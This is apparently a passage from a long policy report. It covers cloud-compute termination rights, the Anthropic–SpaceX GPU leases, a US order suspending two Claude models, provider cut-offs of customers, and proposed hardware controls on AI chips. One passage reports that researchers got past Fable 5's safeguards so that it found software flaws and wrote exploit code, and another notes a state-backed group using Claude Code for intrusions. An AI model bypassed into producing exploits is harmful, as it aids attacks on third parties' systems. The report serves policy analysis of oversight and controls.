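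The chairs would bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, but they don't propose a general ban. They would also fund an American open-weight programme. In the ranking they used, the best American open model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. Amazon's release of Ergo eleven days later may have made it easier to switch from Chinese models. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo completed 74.2% of the tasks on DeepSWE, a software-engineering test, against 77.9% for Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that Ergo cost about 10% less per task.

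Restricting models by function fits the evidence better than restricting them by origin alone, because the same model poses very different risks in a help desk and in the control software of a power grid. The least objectionable recommendation is an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Companies could still use cheap models, and Cursor's customers could have learned that it used Kimi from the list rather than from an outside developer.

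## How rented compute is withdrawn, and by whom

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on rented machines can change it freely, but only while the machines stay available. A company that calls a hosted model depends on its supplier even more directly. Some customers leave by choice, but either kind can also lose access because it broke the terms, its contract ran out, the provider wanted the chips or a government intervened. The warning ranges from 30 seconds to several years.

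### Notice and remedies

Most customers of the large cloud companies accept the provider's standard agreement. Amazon's lets a customer close its account at any time and lets Amazon end the agreement on 30 days' notice. If one side breaches the agreement, the other normally allows 30 days to fix the breach, but Amazon can suspend a customer immediately if it thinks the customer's use creates a security risk or a legal liability. Standard terms also usually limit what a customer can recover in court to about a year's fees, however much the interruption cost.

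| Route | Usual notice | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of terms | 30 days to fix the problem, or none if the provider sees a security or legal risk | Fix the breach, or ask a court to restore service or award damages |
| Expiry or notice | The contract's end date; 30 days for an ordinary account, 90 days in the SpaceX agreements | Time to move, but no compensation if the provider kept to the contract |
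| Provider's own need for the chips | Seconds or minutes for spot machines; providers must normally honour reserved capacity until the contract ends | None for spot machines; damages if the provider takes back capacity it had promised |
| Government order | Often none | A licence application, a lawsuit or negotiation, usually by the supplier |
| Customer's decision to leave | None for pay-as-you-go use; some long contracts allow it only after a serious breach by the supplier | The supplier can collect any minimum payment the customer promised |

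Cloud companies sell spare capacity, known as spot machines, at a discount on condition that they can take it back whenever they need it. Spot machines come with the shortest warnings, two minutes from Amazon and about 30 seconds from Google, so developers use them for work they can save and restart. A provider short of chips can also refuse to sell a customer more machines, which breaks no contract unless the customer has reserved them.

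Some capacity disappears before the customer receives it. According to *Anthropic, Amended*, in the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), Anthropic had about $895 billion of commitments of all kinds by early November 2026. About $214 billion of that is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as the supplier securing finance, buildings or permits. For instance, if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its site, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to it ends. A bank or landlord could therefore block Anthropic's access to capacity without Lambda refusing to supply it.

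### The SpaceX agreements

SpaceX rents Nvidia GPUs to Anthropic under agreements signed and amended between May and October 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes the main terms from Anthropic's prospectus. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion over terms extending into 2029. It will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which is expected in December 2026.

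Neither Anthropic nor SpaceX can cancel during the initial periods, which end in January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. After that, either can leave on 90 days' written notice. The published terms give the months but not the days, so estimates of the earliest exits differ. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026) counts from the start of the month and gets early April and the end of May. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) counts from the end of the month and gets late April and late June. Anthropic left the terms unchanged when it amended the prospectus on 10 November.

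The $120.5 billion is therefore a maximum. If both agreements ran at full price from December 2026 through June 2027, Anthropic would pay about $22 billion for those seven months, or 18% of that. Most of the rest depends on both companies choosing to continue.

In May 2026 Elon Musk described SpaceX's deal with Anthropic as a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice by either side, and wrote that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's", according to CNA's *Musk says SpaceX did not commit to long-term Colossus lease with Anthropic*. The exit right also helped SpaceX keep the contracts private. American securities rules require a company to publish contracts on which its business substantially depends. When officials asked why SpaceX had not filed these, its lawyers replied that either side could leave on 90 days' notice and that SpaceX could easily rent the capacity to someone else, Cape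 Fear Advisors reports.

The companies have since made the deal larger and harder to leave. SpaceX's May prospectus, which Willison (2026) quotes, gave a price of $1.25 billion a month and allowed either side to end the agreements at any time on 90 days' notice. The final version in June ruled out giving notice in the first three months, so the earliest possible notice was in about August. By October, the earliest date for notice had moved to January, and the monthly price had risen about two and a half times.

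Musk has also claimed that SpaceX could reclaim the compute. In the same May post, he promised Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp" but added that if compute became very scarce, "we might need it back at some point". The disclosed terms let SpaceX take the chips back only by giving 90 days' notice after the initial period. SpaceX hasn't published the agreements, so they could contain a broader right that hasn't been reported, but nobody has shown that they do.

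SpaceX has reasons not to use even that right. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, describes a Bloomberg report that SpaceX rented out the site after struggling to use it for its own Grok models. The links to its other data centres were delayed, and the sites' chips were mismatched. IBTimes UK reported that one unnamed customer accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, and that Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic. But SpaceX competes with Anthropic, and in a shortage it could probably find other tenants.

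Anthropic, the customer, may be the one to end its compute contract with SpaceX. On 11 November an account on X posted what it described as a summary of a meeting between Anthropic and financial analysts, according to which the contract would not run past mid-2027. Neither company confirmed this. According to Infobae, Musk replied that SpaceX was willing to take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite to happen. No one reported a cancellation notice, and under the published terms neither side could have given one yet.

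The rumour is somewhat plausible because of cost. In the third quarter Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments. It told investors that this compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute on multi-year contracts. It plans to replace short-term compute as its own leased facilities open. Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to drop the SpaceX agreements first.

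However, the timing favours SpaceX. Either company can give notice from January 2027, but Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of its conditional $214 billion after September 2027. Anthropic's firm commitments bring in new capacity sooner, but if SpaceX gave notice in January, Anthropic would have about three months to replace the machines it rents under the first agreement while chips are scarce.

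### Two models switched off by government order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against use in hacking, and Anthropic offered Mythos only to selected organisations for defensive work. On 12 June, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the letter barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States, and gave no specific details of the security concern.

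Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for every customer that day. Customers could still use its other models. The government had taken no action against Anthropic's chips, and Anthropic still had the weights, but people who had built on Fable lost access to it.

Some businesses may not have realised that they depended on the suspended models. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for affected companies, warns that internal tools can send requests to a model through several layers of software and may switch to the newest version automatically. The guide calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

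The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave weaker models the same task, and several found the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models and outsiders could repeat the test. If the result is right, the order did very little to reduce hacking ability.

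The legal basis was also doubtful. The order was a letter requiring a licence, the same tool that BIS can use for particular chip shipments. Lawyers at Mayer Brown, in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, identify several new features of the order. The department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It counted access over the internet as an export, despite BIS's older advisory opinions. It also relied partly on rules about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia to justify restricting all foreigners. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

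The department relaxed the controls in stages. On 26 June it let certain trusted organisations use Mythos 5 and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the controls on that model. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day, having been unavailable for 19 days. Customers who used Fable through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for Anthropic to restore access there separately.

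The US lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models in return for commitments from the company. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited its agreement to look for and fix security risks, cooperate on procedures for future models and report malicious activity. He added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic fell short or circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised designated officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so the government used the restrictions to gain more power to inspect.

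Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also stops more of users' harmless requests during ordinary coding.

In the same month, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. An informal request can keep a model from customers as effectively as an order, and it leaves them nothing to challenge in court.

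### Providers that cut off customers

Private companies cut off access far more often than governments do, mostly for unpaid bills or fraud. Three disputes since 2021 show what happens when people contest the reason. They involved ordinary cloud and office services, but Amazon and Microsoft could use the same powers against a customer training a model.

Amazon hosted Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, and could read its public posts like anyone else. On 9 January 2021, three days after a mob attacked the US Capitol, Amazon gave notice that it would suspend Parler's account at the end of the next day. It cited 98 posts encouraging violence that it had reported to Parler over the previous weeks. Amazon stopped hosting the site as planned but preserved the data so that Parler could move it.

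Parler sued on 11 January, arguing that the contract entitled it to 30 days to fix any breach. Ten days later a federal judge declined to order Amazon to restore the service, because Parler had not shown that it was likely to win and the contract appeared to let Amazon act immediately. Parler found another host and returned in mid-February.

Microsoft moved much more slowly against Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft hired outside lawyers to investigate. Because the company had promised not to read customers' content, they relied on its business records, such as accounts and staff messages. The records showed that the Israeli defence ministry was using storage in the Netherlands and AI services, which supported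 parts of the story. On 25 September, 50 days after the report, Microsoft disabled particular storage and AI subscriptions but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

The records would probably not have prompted action without the journalists. An earlier Microsoft review, published that May, had found no evidence that the Israeli military used its technology to harm people in Gaza. The delay also made the refusal less effective. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of the Dutch data centre within days of the first story.

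On 18 July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Four days later Microsoft suspended the company's email and Teams accounts without warning. Nayara had done nothing new, and Microsoft needed to know only that the company was on a public sanctions list. Nayara argued that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension and that it had paid for its licences. It went to the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the accounts by 30 July.

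These cases suggest that a provider acts fastest when the reason is visible from outside, as with a public post or a sanctions list. When the alleged harm is inside a customer's files, the provider must either break its promise of privacy or wait for someone else to find the evidence. A dangerous model trained in encrypted memory would be hard to see from outside, like Unit 8200's files and unlike Parler's public posts.

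### The case for letting providers refuse

The main argument for letting providers cut off access is speed, since a provider can close an account in minutes while a court may take months to stop a harmful use of compute. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude Code tool to try to break into roughly 30 targets, an incident it describes in its prospectus, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Only a few of the attempts succeeded, and Anthropic closed the accounts over about ten days as it identified them. Nobody could have cut off model access in this way for the attacker who reportedly used a downloaded DeepSeek model to break into South Korean banks.

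A provider can also limit its refusal. Microsoft kept most of its Israeli contracts in place, and Amazon kept a copy of Parler's data. A provider can reverse most suspensions if it preserves the customer's files, but the harm from a cyberattack or leaked model weights may be permanent.

Governments can cut off access more easily when people depend on an intermediary. The Commerce Department stopped hundreds of millions of people from using Fable with a single letter, because they all reached it through Anthropic. If they had held copies of the weights, officials would have had to find each of them.

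### The case against

The same concentration makes mistakes and abuses more serious. The five largest data-centre companies owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a customer that several of them refuse has few other places to rent compute.

Many of these companies also compete with their customers. Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "gain insight" into its business and compute needs and use this to plan their strategies, Forlini reports. It also warned that they could favour their own AI products in pricing, placement, integration or access to compute, according to NDTV Profit. Companies disclose such risks to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Anthropic did not allege that any of the three had done any of this. Anthropic has some protection, because Google and Amazon can end its main contracts only if a serious breach goes uncorrected.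 A smaller customer on standard terms has no such guarantee.

In June 2025 the head of Windsurf, which makes coding tools, complained that Anthropic had cut most of the company's direct access to Claude models with less than five days' notice. The press was then reporting that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf. An Anthropic founder said that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of compute. Both are normal commercial reasons, and Windsurf's customers had no way to contest either.

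A supplier that is also a rival can act through the government as well. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who raised concerns about Fable and Mythos with senior officials before the June order, according to a source cited in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*. Amazon sells its own models, but it also owns part of Anthropic and earns money from selling Claude, so the order hurt its business too. A responsible company should report a possible security flaw. There is no evidence that Amazon wanted the models withdrawn, but an outsider cannot easily tell a security warning from a competitor's complaint.

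Political motives are similarly hard to rule out. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop dealing with it, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*. Anthropic filed two lawsuits claiming illegal retaliation. The June order may have had nothing to do with that dispute, which was showing signs of easing, and Anthropic attributed the order to a misunderstanding. But according to Bove (2026), Lutnick wrote afterwards that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, a much broader aim than fixing one flaw.

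Foreign customers have the least influence over such decisions. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called the US government's ability to shut off access a "kill switch". Even supporters of export controls on AI models objected to an order that treated allies and adversaries alike. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California pointed out that the order stopped Anthropic's British and Canadian employees from working on the models.

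Mistaken withdrawals matter most when nobody has to correct them. Parler got a judge's decision within two weeks and Nayara got its email back within about eight days, but both had the money and standing to go to court quickly. A start-up that loses its GPUs may run out of cash before a judge reads its complaint, and the usual limit on damages makes suing less worthwhile.

### Proposals for due process

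Few critics of the June order want to abolish the government's power to block a model. Anthropic accepted that officials should be able to stop unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked for consistent rules and protection against "impulse and political favoritism". The FRONTIER Act would partly address these concerns by setting time limits on its emergency orders. The Fable order had no announced end date, and its length depended on negotiation.

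A fair process also needs a standard for when a flaw is serious enough to act on. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a method of bypassing safeguards on how much it lets users do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the technique in the Amazon report would score low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same work. The weakness of this standard is that developers would be writing the test for their own products, so a government would want to check the scores itself.

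Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest that BIS instead publish the technical features that make a model a concern, using an existing category for newly controlled technology. Developers could then find out before release whether they needed a licence, and the same limits would apply to all of them. It would be hard to choose features that still identify models of concern as models improve, and a fixed compute threshold has the same problem.

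Requiring a hearing before every cut-off would remove much of the benefit of acting quickly, because a hacker given 30 days' notice could finish the attack or copy the model. It makes more sense to allow immediate suspension and require a prompt review afterwards, with written reasons, a deadline and preservation of the customer's data. A court can give a first ruling in ten days when it treats a dispute as urgent, as one did in the Parler case.

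These proposals mostly concern governments, so the contract would still govern a decision like Microsoft's suspension of Nayara. A large customer can negotiate a notice period, a right to fix the problem and a promise that the provider will not put its own work first. Smaller customers could get similar protection only if lawmakers required it or providers competed to offer it, and providers have little reason to compete this way while chips are scarce.

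## How chips can be controlled after they are sold

A cloud provider can end a tenant's access, but a company that has sold its chips usually can't take them back or turn them off. It can only refuse to sell more. Nvidia has stopped selling to Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company whose sites held far fewer GPUs than it had imported. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia's general counsel had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after the company blocked some inspections. The listing doesn't stop whoever has the missing chips from using them. Huang accepted that smugglers had taken Nvidia chips into China, but said Nvidia had no proof that Megaspeed was responsible.

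Researchers and lawmakers have proposed four ways for a seller or government to keep some control over chips after they are sold: location checks, licences that expire, limits on linking chips together, and signed records of use. Location checks and signed records need a private key inside the chip, a secret number that the chip uses to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but can't forge one. Nvidia already builds such keys into the H100 for attestation.

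### Timing a chip's reply

A location check uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light.

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the chip's public key.
4. The server works out the greatest distance the signal could have covered in that time.

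greatest distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × signal speed

Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If a server receives a chip's reply 10 milliseconds after sending a request, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km. Cables rarely run straight and the chip needs time to sign its reply, so it is probably much closer.

If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds from a chip that the buyer said would stay in Malaysia, the chip can't be in China. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore. Even if a smuggler used radio links, which carry signals at about 300 km per millisecond, the signal could travel only 1,500 km in the 5 milliseconds available each way. The reply doesn't show that the chip is in the approved building, or even in Malaysia, since much of Sumatra is also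 within range. It also doesn't show who is using the chip, which may be serving a Chinese tenant over the internet.

A slow reply proves little about where a chip is. If a busy network delays the answer to 60 milliseconds, even a chip that is where its owner says it is could be up to 6,000 km away, a range that includes Beijing. Servers near a border need faster replies. A server in Hanoi, about 130 km from China, would need an answer in little more than a millisecond to rule out a chip on the other side. An overseer can narrow the area by timing the chip from several servers and keeping only the places that fit every result. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

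A smuggler can't pass a timed location check by relaying messages through an accomplice in Malaysia. If the chip is in Shenzhen, the signal still has to get there and back, which takes at least 26 milliseconds from Singapore by fibre. But Scher and Thiergart warn that stealing the chip's private key would work. An ordinary computer in Malaysia could then sign the replies while the chip ran in China.

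An offline chip keeps running at full speed but doesn't respond to location checks. The overseer learns only that it has stopped responding, which may be enough to send an inspector to its last known address. But honest owners also disconnect machines from the internet for security, so they would need another way to prove where their chips are.

### Licences that expire

With a renewable licence, the chip itself reacts if the licensor does not renew the licence. The manufacturer builds the licensor's public key into the chip, and the licensor keeps the private key. The licensor could be the manufacturer, a government agency or a group of governments.

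1. The chip generates a random number, and its owner sends this to the licensor.
2. The licensor signs a licence containing that number and an allowance of running time or calculations.
3. The chip checks the signature and adds the allowance to an internal counter.
4. The counter runs down as the chip works. If it reaches zero before a new licence arrives, the chip slows down or stops.

The random number prevents an owner from reusing an old licence or copying one from another chip. The chip needs no network connection, because a licence is a small file that someone can carry to it on a memory stick. An offline chip works normally until its allowance runs out, so a smuggler can't avoid the limit by disconnecting it from the network.

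One proposal from the research organisation RAND would cut a chip to 1% of its performance when its licence expired. A cluster of 37,000 H100s would then do the work of 370. Intel already sells a similar system for ordinary processors, Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to unlock extra features.

Owners with a lot of money at stake would try to disable the counter. The researcher James Petrie proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each able to shut down a different piece of essential circuitry. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about half a percent of the H100's 80 billion. Petrie and colleagues also propose a separate "guarantee processor" that handles all data entering and leaving the AI chip, inside an enclosure that can destroy the chip's secrets if someone opens it. A separate processor is easier to protect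 physically, but one successful attack defeats the whole system, and nobody has measured how much it would slow the chip. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips.

The licensor's private key is the most valuable secret in either design. A thief could use it to license every smuggled chip, and a hardwired public key is hard to replace after a theft. Several governments could share control of licensing, with each licence requiring signatures from all or most of them. Ansari found no prototype of such a system, and nobody has settled what should happen when one government doesn't respond.

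### Limits on linking chips

A manufacturer could also design its chips with the slow outside links that Scher and Thiergart proposed for inference-only sites. In a design called Fixed Set, the manufacturer or a regulator authorises a group of chips to communicate at full speed with each other but only slowly with everything else. One suggested limit on outside traffic is 1 gigabyte a second. The limit needs no renewal, so it would apply whether or not the chips were online.

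Slow links between groups of chips would greatly slow ordinary training but hardly affect answering users. In ordinary training, the groups repeatedly exchange corrections to the model's weights. For a model with 70 billion weights, a full set of corrections, at 2 bytes each, is 140 gigabytes. If a whole group shared a single link carrying 1 gigabyte per second, sending the set would take 140 seconds, while a training step at full speed takes about one second. Answering users requires far less data, because each token of text takes only a few bytes.

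New training methods are reducing this difference by compressing the corrections or exchanging them less often. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. The largest is about a fortieth the size of Llama 3.1, but the methods are improving quickly. Ansari also found no published estimate of a speed limit that would stop frontier training without harming legitimate scientific computing.

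### Signed records of use

The fourth proposal makes a chip's record of use harder to falsify without changing its performance. A protected counter adds up the chip's operations, and the chip periodically signs the total with its private key. The owner passes the signed totals to an overseer, who checks the signatures and looks for gaps. Another version records fingerprints of a model's weights during training. Inspectors take these records from a sample of chips and re-run parts of the training to see whether the results match.

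A chip can keep recording while offline, and an inspector can collect the record later. The record has no effect unless an inspector collects it, so this method works much better with owners who have agreed to inspections than with smugglers.

The H100 already counts its operations, memory accesses and data traffic. Nvidia designed these counters to help engineers find faults, and owners can reach them through the firmware. Ansari considers reusing them the cheapest way to meter the chip, but also the weakest against an owner who wants to cheat.

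### Which controls exist

Ansari's April 2026 assessment rates each mechanism on a four-step scale. A "currently deployable" mechanism has a working system, a "near-term" one needs only engineering, one that "requires R&D" is plausible but lacks a working prototype, and a "speculative" one is only a concept.

| Control | Who holds the private key | If the chip is offline | Ansari's rating | Shipped products |
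|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | The chip | Gives no answer but keeps working | Near-term in software; requires R&D with strong protection against tampering | Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software |
| Renewable licence | The licensor | Works until the licence runs out | Requires R&D | None for AI accelerators; Intel On Demand for ordinary processors |
| Linking limit | Whoever approves the group | Limit still applies | Speculative on the chip; near-term for limits on a site's network | None on the chip |
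| Signed record | The chip | Keeps recording until someone collects the data | Requires R&D | Unprotected counters |

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the R&D-stage controls, and that widespread use would take another four years. Chips sold in the meantime would lack the controls. If sales of compute keep growing 2.5-fold a year, these older chips would make up about 16% of all compute ever sold after two years of controlled sales, and less than 3% after four years.

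### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia first described the program now called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as an opt-in service that customers install themselves. It reports the power use, temperature, faults and settings of a customer's GPUs to an online dashboard. According to Nvidia's later technical description, each GPU also signs a report of its firmware and settings, which an Nvidia service checks daily against the expected values. The software on customers' machines, whose source code Nvidia has published, can read the GPUs' data but can't change their settings. The system also uses communication delays to estimate where GPUs are, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

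On 30 November 2026, three days before the Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use the software so that the Commerce Department could audit where their chips are. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* says the program covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Megaspeed alone imported more than that. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for refusing.

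The software's signed checks work on Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. A smuggler can also leave the software off any chips it plans to divert. Nvidia would notice only by comparing installed chips with its sales, and Huang told senators that the leak is "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". Some legitimate buyers have a reason to install it. A sales executive at a server company with a Malaysian hub told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that the company would gladly install the software if doing so helped its customers get export approval.

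### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott cleared the Act on 3 December for inclusion in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Both chambers still have to pass the final package.

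The bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that companies export or that change hands abroad. It would let officials find a chip but not turn it off. The March text defines the mechanism to include software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, and Commerce could choose to require only periodic site audits. Commerce could also waive some requirements that harmed American competitiveness.

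Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced, so an owner could move incriminating items off site before auditors arrived. Rehman has no legal training, but the weakness is real, and Commerce could fix it by requiring short-notice visits. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* compared tracking methods in September 2026 and found that timing a chip's replies was the cheapest, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

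The industry has publicly disagreed about whether such checks would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed the conversation. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence abroad makes it hard to argue that software checks are infeasible.

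The defence package also includes the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act. The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to chips abroad, a power BIS has so far claimed under older law. The Match Act covers chipmaking equipment. Separately, the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in May 2026. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, it would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines resulting from their information, and it still needs a House vote. Informants could report chips that never respond to a location check.

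Foster plans to go further next year with a bill requiring every advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting. The bill would make the proposal for renewable licences law, although no AI chip yet has the necessary hardware.

### Nvidia's case against remote shut-off

Nvidia supports tracking its chips by software but opposes building in any way to disable them. Its post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that such a control would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and that one flaw could disable equipment everywhere, including medical scanners and air-traffic systems. It compares the control to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

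The post also cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993. The government would have held copies of the keys so that investigators could read encrypted calls. Security researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and buyers distrusted it. This history only partly supports Nvidia's argument. The best-known flaw, which Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users block the government's access while keeping the encryption. This suggests that a built-in control may fail against the people it targets, which is a different risk from hackers taking it over.

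Nvidia distinguishes hardware controls from "optional software features, controlled by the user". That distinction is weaker now that some customers must install its Fleet Intelligence software to buy chips. Still, as TechSpot points out, the software can't disable a GPU, so a hacker who broke into it might learn where a company's chips are and how busy they are but couldn't use it to turn them off.

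### Chinese suspicion and the turn to Huawei

In the summer of 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, the company's weakened chip for China. heise online's *Nvidia's response to China* reports that the agency accused Nvidia of building in kill switches and extensive tracking. The agency cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking but published no evidence that the H20 contained such a feature. Shortly after the summons, Nvidia denied the accusation in a post published in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

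China then began to restrict foreign chips. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that the same agency had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. In November 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing had told new state-funded data centres to use only domestic chips, and those less than 30% complete to remove foreign ones. Eastland reports that Nvidia still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October 2026, although it has stopped selling the H200 there.

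Huawei, which had nominally overtaken Nvidia in China by the end of 2025, was the obvious beneficiary. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has long argued that American restrictions hand the Chinese market to Huawei, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang's Congress grilling*.

### Do controls drive buyers away or help attackers?

China's behaviour is weaker evidence that built-in controls reduce sales than it first appears. If Nvidia is right, the chip that the regulators objected to had no such controls, so leaving them out did not win Beijing's trust. China also had an industrial reason to favour Huawei whatever Nvidia did. And Chinese users kept buying smuggled Nvidia chips in large numbers, which suggests that they cared more about performance than about the risk of hidden controls.

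Buyers in other countries are a better test, because location checks would apply to them. They have few alternatives for now, since Huawei produces far less computing power than Nvidia. Over a decade they might invest in other suppliers, especially if the control let Washington switch off their data centres. The June order against Fable already led some European lawmakers to complain of an American "kill switch". Ansari thinks hardware shut-off is technically possible after more research, but considers it politically speculative because few states would accept depending on another government in this way.

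Supporters of chip controls reply that a narrow design which outsiders can inspect avoids most of these problems. This is largely convincing for location checks. The chip signs a random number with a key it already has, nothing in the exchange can slow the chip down, and its response can reveal a country or region without the exact address. The main new risk is that someone obtains a map of where the chips are. Buyers already trust Nvidia with far more, because it signs the firmware that starts every GPU.

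Open designs help less with licences. Petrie and colleagues recommend open-source designs for the security processor so that anyone can look for flaws, but a buyer has no practical way to confirm that a finished chip exactly matches the published design. Even a flawless design would let the licensor withhold renewals, since licences exist to give it that power. A cyberattack that kept the licensor offline until the chips used up their remaining allowance could slow them all down at once. Longer licences would give honest owners more time to cope with a disruption, but would also let smugglers use stolen chips for longer.

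Buyers also have to consider whether a narrow control could be expanded later. Manufacturers could add functions through firmware updates, and Foster's planned licensing bill shows that some supporters of location checks already want more. The March version of the Chip Security Act neither requires nor forbids remote shut-off. Congress could reassure buyers by stating in the act that the mechanism may report a chip's location but may not change how it runs.

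## How to keep running when a supplier withdraws

An organisation can lose its AI service even though nobody can yet switch off its chips remotely. Cloud companies have outages, developers withdraw models, governments issue orders, and in March 2026 drones hit several data centres. Whether the organisation can carry on depends on what it has at that moment, including a copy of the model, machines to run it on, electricity and people who know how to restart it.

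A hospital group that uses a language model to summarise patients' records could rent machines in someone else's data centre, own everything, or choose a disconnected on-site installation, where a cloud company's software runs on machines in the hospital's building with no link to the company's network. The table gives rough estimates of how long the service would last after a supplier withdrew if the hospital had made no other preparations. The last column assumes an open-weight model and open-source software.

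| Cause | Tenancy | Disconnected on-site installation | Full ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
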